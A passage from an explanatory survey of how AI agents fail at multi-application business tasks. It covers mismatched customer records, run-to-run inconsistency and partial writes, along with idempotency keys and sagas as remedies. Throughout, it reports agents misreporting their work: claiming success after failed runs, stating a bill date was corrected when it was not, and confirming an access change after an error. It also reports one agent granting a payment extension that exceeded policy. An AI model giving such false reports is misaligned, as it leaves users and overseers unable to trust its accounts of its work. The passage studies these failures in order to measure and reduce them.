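The balance report could not reveal the mistake, because it only adds up the invoices and payments recorded under each customer. Here they were all recorded under the same wrong customer, so the total was right. To find the problem, the agent would have had to search for Arcturus Digital by name or open the customer record and check its type.

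Six of the nine models that Shi and colleagues compared failed the customer check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro created the wrong kind of customer, as Opus 4.6 did, while the other three that failed apparently created none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus created the company correctly. Half of the six models that created a customer therefore chose the wrong kind, which suggests that the form is easy to misread.

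The models also lost points for mistakes unrelated to the customer record. Because of such mistakes, Gemini and GPT-5.4 scored 6 and 7 points, fewer than Opus 4.6's 8. Opus itself lost 15 points for them. For instance, it left the deal in Twenty marked as new instead of won, and the grader found no follow-up tasks.

### Would a bookkeeper accept the result?

A person looking at the balance report might not see a failure. The amount was right and the company's name was on the same line, so a colleague who knew Elena Vasquez would understand the entry. On this view, the grader penalized a label, and did so four times because every later check used the same name.

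The objection is partly right. Ten points is a poor measure of the damage, because the invoices and the payment did exist. Accounting programs usually link invoices to an internal customer number, so a person might have fixed everything by correcting one customer record. The company's total revenue and receivables would have been right even before that fix.

But the result differed from both what the user had asked for and what the agent believed it had done. The task required a company customer, and the agent's own notes listed one. Three other models created the company customer through the same form, so it was possible.

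Suppose a colleague later wants to send Arcturus Digital a third invoice, searches for the company and finds no customer by that name. The colleague would probably create one, which would split the client's debts between two accounts. A statement for Arcturus Digital would then leave out the $55,000, and a credit check would understate its debt.

When Arcturus Digital paid, the name on the bank transfer would not match the customer on the open invoice. A program that matches payments by name might leave the money unassigned, and the client could get a reminder for an invoice it had already paid. An automatic link between Twenty and BigCapital could fail in the same way, because it would look for a company when the customer is recorded as an individual.

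If BigCapital printed the display name, the invoice would be made out to Elena Vasquez personally. The client's accounts department could reject it, and in countries with a value-added tax, the client might be unable to reclaim the tax without an invoice in its own name. If she later changed jobs, someone might also deactivate her record without realizing that it held the client's account.

The mistake therefore takes little work to correct at first, but it takes more with every record that someone adds to either account.

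Other failures are closer to grading artifacts, such as a date written in a different but equally clear format. One way to tell these from real errors is to consider how the next person or program will use the record. An email that gives $132,000 instead of $156,000 could lead to a wrong forecast or commission, while a reworded sentence in a chat message often changes nothing.

### Matching records as a separate task

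Agents' trouble with matching is surprising because language models do it well when asked directly. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026), GPT-5.2 combined datasets about video games, companies and music. One step was schema matching, which means finding the fields that hold the same kind of information. The model matched all 67 fields correctly, as human data engineers had. It succeeded even with two datasets whose columns had names such as "Attribute_1", because it could infer their meaning from the values.

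Entity matching means deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Conventional matching programs trained on examples labeled by GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 score of 0.937, compared with 0.916 for those trained on human labels. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and its maximum is 1.) In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters reached 0.982 when asked whether two records referred to the same entity.

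These tests show the model both records side by side and ask whether they match. In the Meridian task, an agent may open the first deal that its search returns and never see the other two. In BigCapital, nothing prompted Opus 4.6 to check whether its new customer was the same kind of thing as the company in Twenty. This contrast suggests that agents fail more often because they don't notice that records need matching than because they misjudge a match. The evidence is indirect because the tests use different models and records. A direct comparison would show the same models the pairs they confused during a task and ask whether each pair matches.

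The good results may also not fully carry over to business software. Steiner and Bizer used public data that GPT-5.2 may have seen in training, and simple tables in which each field has exactly one counterpart. BigCapital's customer form has no single counterpart in Twenty, which stores companies and people as separate records.

GPT-5.2 was also less reliable at deciding which of several conflicting values was correct. For the company data, rules chosen using human-checked examples gave the right value 86 percent of the time. Rules chosen using the model's examples did so 71 percent of the time, or 74 percent when the model could search the web. The test covered at most 23 companies. Steiner and Bizer found that most of the gap arose because the datasets described the companies at some point in the past, while the model supplied their current revenue and headquarters.

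## Can an agent's report of success, or one successful run, be trusted?

An agent's last message is its report to the user, but the basic agent loop doesn't check that report against the records. If the agent reports success when the records are wrong, the run is a false completion.

Shepard and Salimans found that on AutomationBench in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72 percent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 percent. All three failed at least nine tasks in ten, so a claim of success was weak evidence that the task had been done. Even if Opus 4.7 reported every real success, only about 13 percent of its claims of success were true. On the same assumption, the figure is about 10 percent for Gemini and 9 percent for GPT-5.4.

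### How often are the reports wrong?

A user who reads "done" needs to know how often such messages are true. That depends on how often the agent fails and how often it claims success after failing.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, where agents serve the customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program sorted the 1,730 failed runs by phrases in the agent's closing message, such as "successfully" or "unable", and a manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 percent of them. About 36 percent of the failures were false completions, in which the agent claimed success. Because the agents succeeded in 82 percent of all runs, only about 7 percent of their claims of success were false, assuming that they claimed success in every successful run.

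An agent's reports of success can therefore become more reliable as it completes more tasks, even if it gets no better at noticing its failures. In November, the best agent on AutomationBench completed 56.3 percent of the tasks. If it still reported success on 72 to 91 percent of the tasks it failed, as the April models did, about 59 to 64 percent of its reports of success would be true.

Models differ widely in how often they claim success after failing. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 did so in 13 percent of its failures, two Claude models in 30 to 35 percent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it often used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

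An independent check may also discourage false claims of success. In Advani's study, false completions made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. However, only the telecom tasks had such a check, and they produced just 15 false completions, so something else about them could explain the difference.

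*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder and recorded how often agents ended a run by marking the task complete. Four of the six agents that read pages as text did this in at least 99 percent of runs, but 54 to 85 percent of the runs they marked complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the task complete in about 65 percent of runs, and 55 and 58 percent of those runs had failed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation, and finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

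*RUIBench* (November 2026) reports the newest rates, for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlling robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 percent. A separate judge, shown only the final images the agents had already received, identified 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's as false. Unless the judge also rejected many true claims, the agents usually had enough evidence to notice the failure.

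The table gives the share of failures in which the agent claimed success.

| Test | Published | Agents | Failures with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7; GPT-5.4; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72%; 84%; 91% |
| tau2-bench | June 2026 | Eight models | 36% overall, from 13% to 79% by model |
| AppWorld | June 2026 | GPT-4o and three other older models | 76% |
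| RUIBench | November 2026 | Claude Code; Codex | 82%; 71% |

The AppWorld figure covers only failures in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure. Advani also left out two agent designs whose reports were uninformative because they always recorded success when they finished. The tests differ too much to show a trend. The April figures appear to be the most recent for office work across many applications.

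Some false reports describe work that the agent did correctly but in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combined two sets of changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the main project, while the request it was supposed to update was linked to a contributor's separate copy. The tests were good evidence that the program worked, but they didn't check where the agent uploaded it.

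### The bill dated 19 March

Shi and colleagues followed Claude Opus 4.6's log on SaaS-Bench's reimbursement task, case bof_023. At step 124, the agent noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and set out to correct it. The record had not changed by step 210, but the agent reported the date as 20 March and did not mention the mistake.

The agent made two separate mistakes after entering the wrong date. It never did a read-back, which means rereading a record after changing it to confirm that the change took effect. It also took the date in its report from the plan, although the only date it had noted from the record was 19 March.

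Avoiding either mistake would have helped. The agent could have read the bill back, discovered that the correction had failed, and tried again. Or it could have reported only what it had observed, telling the user that the bill had the wrong date at first and that it hadn't confirmed the correction. The user would then have needed to check only one field.

After the payment, the agent also saw that the bill was marked "Paid", and its report cited a list of unpaid bills that showed a zero balance. Both facts were true, but they would have been true with either date. A report can look well supported because it confirms many details, yet still not cover the one that is wrong.

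It is unclear why the correction failed. The agent may not have saved the form, or BigCapital may not have accepted the change. Shi and colleagues point out that web applications often process changes with a delay or show an outdated page, so an agent can't assume that a click had its intended effect.

### Failed runs that look finished

Microsoft built a benchmark called ThinkingBox to catch such failures. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (August 2026) gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and confirms the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, as the guest discovers at check-in.

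ThinkingBox has 507 tasks from five invented organizations: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and reveals some details, such as a booking number, only when the agent asks. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task and reset the records before each run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) later extended the results to 18 models.

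After each run, a program compares the records with the single correct result for that task. The run fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for instance whether it told the guest that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed. In the other 477, the final message doesn't count, so an agent could pass with correct records and a false report. ThinkingBox therefore does not measure how accurate reports are in general.

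One failed run shows how an agent can ignore direct evidence of failure. An employee of the bank asked for write access to an administration tool instead of read-only access. The agent checked his position in the personnel system Workday and his current access in Okta, which manages permissions. It then tried to grant the new access, but Okta returned an error because he already had access. The agent still told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." It should have removed the old access first, granted and checked the new access, and recorded the change in the support program Zendesk, but it did none of these things.

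In another run, the report was accurate but the action was wrong. A customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay. The agent saw that she had already received two extensions in 12 months, the maximum for her type of account, but granted a third. It correctly reported the new due date and the total of three extensions. Someone who read the report without knowing the limit would have seen nothing wrong.

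The person asking may also be satisfied when the work is incomplete. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer asked about a missing package, received the correct status of her support ticket and replied, "Thanks, that solves it." But the agent had left the ticket open, although the shop's policy required it to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated.

Li, Ko and colleagues examined all 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many looked complete. They counted a run as ending cleanly if its final message was not empty, contained the agreed completion marker and asked no question.

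| What the failed run looked like | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ended cleanly | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| Ended cleanly and used a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The same, with no error in the last reply from a tool | 53,697 | 67.2% |

A clean ending is therefore almost useless as a sign of success. The models succeeded in 34 percent of all runs, and at most 38 percent of the runs that ended cleanly were successful, even assuming that every successful run ended cleanly. These totals include some weak models, and a clean ending would look like a better sign of success for an agent that succeeds more often.

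An agent can end a run cleanly after refusing a request, so a clean ending is not always a claim of success, but most of these agents had tried to do something. The final records had a wrong value in 78 percent of failed runs, an unwanted addition or change in 43 percent, and a missing one in 25 percent, with some runs in more than one group. On SaaS-Bench, by contrast, missing records were the most common problem. Agents there had to navigate web pages, while ThinkingBox gives them a ready-made list of tools.

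Many agents also had earlier signs that something was wrong. Averaged over 14 models, about 80 percent of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. This figure may overstate the role of these problems, because Li, Ko and colleagues counted any failed run with one of them in this category, even if something else had also gone wrong.

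It is less clear how many of the 507 tasks cross applications, because the paper's statistics count the systems available in each organization, from three at the bank to 18 at the consulting firm, but not the systems each task needs. Its four examples of failed runs all involve support tickets and at least one other kind of record, so work across several systems seems to be common. But working across applications is easier here than in AutomationBench, because the agent doesn't have to discover which applications exist or how to call them.

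### At least once, or every time?

When a company has seen an agent succeed at a task once, two measures can help it judge how likely the agent is to succeed over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Suppose two agents each face the same two tasks. Agent A always completes one and never completes the other. Agent B has an even chance on both. Each completes half of its runs on average, but two runs per task are enough to tell them apart:

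| Agent | Single run (pass@1) | At least one of two (pass@2) | Both of two (pass^2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Over 20 runs of each task, B would almost certainly complete each at least once, but its chance of completing a given task every time would be about one in a million.

Pass@k is the relevant measure if someone can recognize a good result and discard the others. That is hard in live applications, because a second attempt starts from whatever records the first one left behind. The agent's own reports are also a poor way to choose among attempts. Pass^k is more relevant to a job the agent must repeat every day without supervision.

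On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5 percent of tasks on a single run but only 47.5 percent on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4 to 17.6 percent. If Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance of solving any task on each run, and the runs were independent, it would solve only about 0.03 percent of tasks on all 20 (0.665^20). Its actual result is more than a thousand times higher, so most of its successes must come from tasks it nearly always solves.

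Kimi-K3's 17.6 percent is an estimate. Li, Ko and colleagues take the share of runs that passed on each task and raise it to the 20th power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs counts as 36 percent of a task. Kimi-K3 passed 68 of the 507 tasks every time, or 13.4 percent. The method also explains why Microsoft gives 25.3 percent for GPT-5.4 in August and the later paper gives 30.6 percent, although both report that the model passed 128 tasks every time.

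The table uses the actual counts. Its last column is the share of each model's successful runs that were on tasks the model always passed.

| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Successful runs that came from always-passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 78% |
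| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 23% |

The last column is the best guide to how far one successful run can be trusted. If Opus 5 succeeds once on a randomly chosen task from this benchmark, there is a 71 percent chance that it also passed that task in the other 19 runs. For Kimi-K3, the chance is only 23 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but a success by Opus 5 is a much better predictor of what will happen next time.

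Opus 5 also failed more consistently. It failed 106 tasks in every run, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4 and 31 for Kimi-K3. A company with a reliable way to check results might therefore get more tasks done by running Kimi-K3 repeatedly. Without such a check, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would be safer, even though Astra's average is lower than GPT-5.4's.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the test, because the language model that plays the user varies its wording and sometimes makes things up. Two other models checked a sample of its replies and labeled 10.4 percent of those to GPT-5.4 as unsupported, compared with 1.7 percent of those to Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the "unsupported" labels they checked across all models. But one invented detail can spoil a series of 20 successes, so GPT-5.4 may be somewhat more consistent than the table suggests.

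Technical errors have a similar effect, because Li, Ko and colleagues count them as failed runs. If such errors hit one run in 200 at random, they would lower the average by only half a percent but interrupt about 10 percent of otherwise perfect series.

The same model can be much more consistent on other work. Li, Ko and colleagues also used the ThinkingBox software to run 164 short programming tasks five times each. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0 percent of them at least once and 88.4 percent all five times. The business tasks were run twenty times each, which gives an agent more chances to fail, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. But the programming results suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from the longer business work, with its rules, conversations and linked records.

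### How the same task can end so differently

SaaS-Bench shows this variation between runs in tasks that clearly cross applications. Shi and colleagues ran each of four models three times and kept its best score on each task, which raised the average partial score by about eight points over a single run. Retries would gain at most this much in practice, because the figure assumes that someone can always identify the best attempt.

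The differences on individual tasks were much larger. One task, about an employee's grievance, involves the business system ERPNext, the customer database Twenty and the ticketing program Pretix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 on it in three runs from the same starting records. In the run that scored 0.21, it stalled during the work in ERPNext. In the run that scored 0.68, it finished that work, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks in Twenty, and failed only in Pretix.

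The reimbursement task produced similar swings:

| Run | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Qwen would seem as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from the first run alone, since both scored 0.80, and Gemini would seem no better than Doubao. In the third run, Gemini did far better than Qwen. Only Doubao performed consistently, with poor results in every run.

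Shi and colleagues attribute these swings to early choices that are hard to reverse. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so from one run to the next it may open a different application first, read an unclear field differently, or skip a failed step instead of retrying it. That choice then becomes part of the history the model uses to choose its next action. In the grievance task, an agent could spend 50 steps on an unfamiliar form and have too few left for the remaining applications.

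An early choice can also change the records that later steps depend on. In the Arcturus Digital task, adding the contact person's name to the customer form put all the later invoices under the wrong customer. Two runs that differ only in that choice can end with very different scores, even if the agent is equally careful afterwards.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs of programming tasks with three models. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly.

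This supports the first part of the explanation, that runs separate early. It is weaker evidence that the early choices decide the result, since two different strategies can both succeed. Researchers could test whether they do by restarting many copies of an agent from each of several points in a run. If nearly all the copies succeeded from one point and nearly all failed from a slightly later one, a choice made between those points probably caused the failures.

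### What a stable average can hide

AutomationBench's scores come from a single run per task, and Shepard and Salimans report that they typically vary by no more than 1 percent from run to run. This need not contradict the results above, because an average over hundreds of tasks can be stable even if the result on each task varies almost at random between runs.

An agent with a 10 percent chance of completing each of 600 benchmark tasks would complete about 60 in a typical pass. Its score would typically vary by only about seven tasks, or 1.2 percentage points, but two passes would have only about six completed tasks in common. Another agent might complete the same 60 tasks every time. Both agents would score about 10 percent, and both scores would look stable from one pass to the next.

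Kimi-K3 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 408 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks. If the runs are independent, its average score across all the tasks would still typically change by no more than about two points from one run through the benchmark to the next, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out.

But averages are not always this stable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pass. A lead of two or three points may therefore be chance. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 0.3 points apart on AutomationBench.

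Single runs also make it harder to compare what two models can do. Gemini failed 71 percent of the tasks that Opus 4.7 completed. This suggests that the models have different strengths, but Opus may have completed some of those tasks by luck. If both models had an independent 10 percent chance of completing each task, Gemini would fail about 90 percent of the tasks that Opus completed, even though the two were equally capable. Running Opus again would show how much of the difference is chance.

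## What happens when a change goes through in one application but not in another?

When a run fails partway, the changes the agent has already made usually stay in place. The result is a partial write, in which some changes went through and others did not. Even a careful agent can cause one, because a lost connection or an expired login can interrupt the work.

A single database can prevent this with a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Separate systems can share a transaction through a procedure called two-phase commit. Each system first confirms that it can make its change, and a coordinator then tells them all to go ahead. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) points out that the procedure adds overhead and can leave systems blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

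Every system also has to support the procedure, and separate SaaS applications usually don't. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) argues that an agent's software can't make up for this. If the software crashes partway through a series of irreversible changes, it can't undo the ones it has already made and may be unable to finish the rest.

### A refund in three applications

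Suppose an agent has to refund a customer €240 through the accounting system, record the refund in the customer database and email the customer to confirm it. The payment goes through, but the database update fails, and the agent sends the email anyway. The customer has the money and a correct message, but an employee who checks only the database will see no refund and may issue it again.

The right response depends on why the update failed. In each row of the table, the accounting system has already paid.

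| Problem with the update | What the agent sees | Refund in the customer database | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | An error | Missing | Log in again and repeat the update |
| Rate limit (too many requests) | An error, often with a waiting time | Missing | Wait and repeat the update |
| Rejected field | An error about the field | Missing | Correct the field and repeat the update |
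| Delayed update | A success message, but the old record | Saved but not yet visible | Wait and look again |
| Timeout | No reply | Missing, saved or still on its way | Find out before repeating the update |

Clear errors are the easiest to handle. In an example from Wan's *APIFlow-Bench*, a test from the software company Postman, the error message for an expired login includes the address for renewing it. But repeating a request won't fix every error, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes a temporary rate limit from a suspended account, where retrying is no use.

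*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes services that report success after saving only some of the data. An agent that checks only whether a refund record exists would miss an empty amount field, so it has to check the record's contents too.

### Why a timeout can lead to a second payment

A timeout is more dangerous during the payment. The agent sees the same thing whether the request failed, the accounting system paid but its reply was lost, or the payment is still in progress.

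Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare an agent's possible responses under each hidden outcome. One response uses an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Applied to the refund, their comparison gives these numbers of payments:

| Agent's response | The request failed | The payment is in progress | The payment is complete but not yet visible |
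|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request with its original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat it with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop and report the uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent a duplicate on its own. An agent that always completes the refund when the original request has failed must send a second request at some point. If the original request is only slow and hasn't gone through by then, the agent has exactly the same information as if it had failed, so it sends the second request anyway. When the original request then goes through, the customer receives two payments.

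If an agent knew the longest time a request can take, it could avoid this by waiting that long and then checking. But few APIs document such a limit.

Li also measured how often agents cause duplicates. The test, Limbo, has six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and injects 12 kinds of fault. The results cover 25,930 runs by nine models in several kinds of agent software. A hidden log records every completed action, so a double charge counts even if the agent later refunds it.

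Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated an action in 0.5 percent of runs when it had succeeded and only the reply was lost, because they usually checked before trying again. They caused duplicates in 56 percent of runs when the action went through 90 seconds after the request, with rates ranging from 25 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 percent for Grok 4.7.

These rates may be higher in ordinary work, because every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once. In a comparison of six models, removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent for slow requests.

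The leading models caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. Their duplicate rate was 13 percent for these actions, compared with 28 to 31 percent for unprotected actions that they could check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, instead of relying on records that did not yet show the action. Asking would probably help less in practice, because a real employee might not know the answer.

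A user would rarely learn about a duplicate from the agent. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate.

Agent software can also cause duplicates by retrying an action before the model sees the error. In Limbo, every action happened exactly once in 72 percent of runs, but automatic retries reduced that to 50 percent.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem by running each task with and without a fault. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79 percent of the fault-free runs. Among runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded, automatic retries after a lost reply led to a correct result only 21 percent of the time. The leading models Li tested handled lost replies far better, probably because they could check before deciding whether to retry.

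### What idempotency keys can and cannot do

The agent or its software creates a key, which is a label such as "refund-4471", and sends it with the payment request. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The original request has to include the key, because the service can't connect a key that first appears in a retry to an earlier payment.

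In Limbo's standard version, only the billing service and one social network accept keys. Li compared this with a version in which every service accepts them for actions that are unsafe to repeat. The table shows how often four models caused duplicates.

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
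| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It timed out and succeeded later | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a group of changes went through before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the keys without special instructions in 98 percent of runs with a fault. Most of the remaining duplicates for slow requests came from agents that sent no key the first time. Two agents changed the key when they retried, for instance by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate.

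Keys also gave correct results more often than waiting did, and much faster. When requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through, waiting up to an hour before checking gave a correct result in 84 percent of runs, and the average run lasted 50 minutes. Keys that the software attached automatically gave a correct result in 94 percent of runs, and the average run lasted 1.5 minutes.

Sah and colleagues found an even larger benefit. Recovery after a lost reply rose from 33 percent when only some services recognized keys to 97 percent when all did.

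A model may still choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one for the same request. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the valid key. Software that stores the key and attaches it to every retry would remove this risk.

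A key also doesn't show the agent whether a change went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) repeatedly crashed an agent's software just after it had changed a record. Keys prevented duplicates in all 100 trials, but the software could not determine in any trial whether the change had gone through unless it checked the target system. When it checked, it could determine this in all 100. In the refund example, a key would keep the company from paying twice, but the agent still wouldn't know whether to tell the customer that the money was on its way.

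The full system, which also kept tamper-evident logs, ran at about a seventh of the speed of an unprotected one. When faults stopped it from saving its logs, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu used stored model responses from only 24 constructed cases, so the trials are better evidence of how the software behaves than of how often such failures occur.

Many services give agents no standard way to use keys. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's standard labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no field for a key, a status check or an undo action. A developer can add these to a tool, but the agent then has to learn how each tool handles them.

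*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout standard whose web interface requires a key to prevent duplicate orders. The standard's version for the Model Context Protocol does not require the key, so repeating a valid request without one can produce a second payment and a second order.

### Changes that stop halfway

Keys for individual requests don't help much when a larger change is half finished. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows before a change, during it, and after it but before the reply. Each workflow had several steps. One, for example, installed a new version of an online service and then sent users to it. The table shows the share of interrupted runs that recovered, counting only those whose matching run without a fault had succeeded.

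| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys, which only some services recognized | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All recoveries from interruptions during the change occurred in the online-service workflow. The software detected that the new version was already running, so it skipped the installation and redirected the users. In another workflow, the check did not detect half-uploaded data. In a third, the interrupted program had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent's software had no way to remove it. An agent therefore needs a way to detect unfinished work and a way to repair it.

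Each of these workflows took place within one kind of system. A half-finished refund may be easier to repair, because the payment and the database entry are separate records that an agent can inspect. But the agent needs access to both applications and a way to match the two records.

### Sagas, or undoing completed steps

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another approach, the saga, in 1987 for long database operations. A saga divides the work into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the software reverses the third, second and first, in that order.

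For the refund, a strict saga would take back the €240 because the customer database had rejected a field. Correcting the field is better, so reversal makes sense mainly when the agent can't complete the remaining steps. Reversal is also risky when the agent doesn't know whether the refund went through, because it might charge the customer €240 for a refund that never arrived. Trofimov and Novikov call this error orphaned compensation.

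Chang and Geng adapted the idea for language models. Their system, SagaLLM, stores each step's inputs, results and links to other steps outside the context window. The agent can then cancel a hotel room even if the booking number is no longer in its context. They tested the system in March 2025 on four planning problems, not in live applications, so their results provide little evidence about real partial writes.

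*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that logs every tool call. After an error, the system tries again, then looks for another tool, and reverses the completed steps only if both fail. On tau2-bench, it raised the success rate from 82 to 97 percent in airline tasks and from 90 to 100 percent in retail tasks. A run could also count as successful if the agent declined the task and left no unwanted changes.

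In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new system succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with instructions on how to recover.

With GPT-5.4, all four setups failed in all three runs. The samples are too small to show which system is better, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. But the failures show that adding a saga system doesn't guarantee a clean reversal.

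The system also assumes that a step had no side effects if it finds no compensating action for that step. This default is risky because it would be wrong for a step such as sending an email.

### What cannot be undone

An agent can send a correction after an email, but it can't make the customer forget the original. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier starts work after receiving an offer, and withdrawing the offer doesn't undo that work.

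The same problem can arise even when every request succeeds. In another of their examples, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

Software like *Atomix* (2026) can delay such actions by grouping related tool calls and holding back their effects until the group is ready. But if it has to release several irreversible effects, a crash between them can still leave the work half done. For the refund, a simple improvement is to send the email only after confirming both the payment and the database entry.

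Agents do not seem to take extra care on their own when an action is irreversible. After an unclear failure in Limbo, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking first in 9.6 percent of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3 percent. The difference may be due to chance.

### When other people change the records

A task can also go wrong because records change while the agent is working. Suppose the agent reads a refund of €240 in the customer database, and a colleague then lowers it to €180. If the agent pays €240, it has acted on a stale read, a value that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed. If it then saves the whole customer record with the old amount, it also overwrites the colleague's edit.

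Some tests notify the agent of such changes, but others don't. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) delivers a correction, such as a new conference date or a smaller budget, when the agent first uses the affected information. In most tasks, the reply contains the old information along with a notice of the change, so the agent has to read the record again. *EnvOS* (2026) also includes unannounced changes, which an agent can discover only by rereading the record before it acts. The paper reports that acting on outdated information was a dominant kind of failure in STT-Arena, a similar benchmark.

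In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents with 12 kinds of fault, including timeouts and week-old values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest 77. In most failures, the agents confidently used incorrect information instead of stopping with an error.

Even if an agent notices new information, it may not revise its plan correctly. Chang and Geng asked Claude 3.7 to schedule a family dinner for 6:00 p.m., then said that one guest's flight would land at 4:00 p.m. instead of 1:00 p.m. The new schedule moved dinner to 6:30, left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, although the original request ruled out all three. This is one example from an old model, and newer models may do better.

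Rereading a record just before changing it reduces the risk of acting on outdated information, but someone can still edit the record between the read and the write. With a conditional write, the application accepts the change only if the record is still in the state the agent expects. If the application rejects the change, the agent should read the record again and reconsider, since the same request would fail again.

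Conditional writes can also prevent duplicates. In Xu's tests with lost or delayed replies, systems without keys repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates. They repeated none of the 34 changes to a case's status, because the application accepted each change only if the case still had its earlier status.

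## Do agents keep track of where information came from and who may see it?

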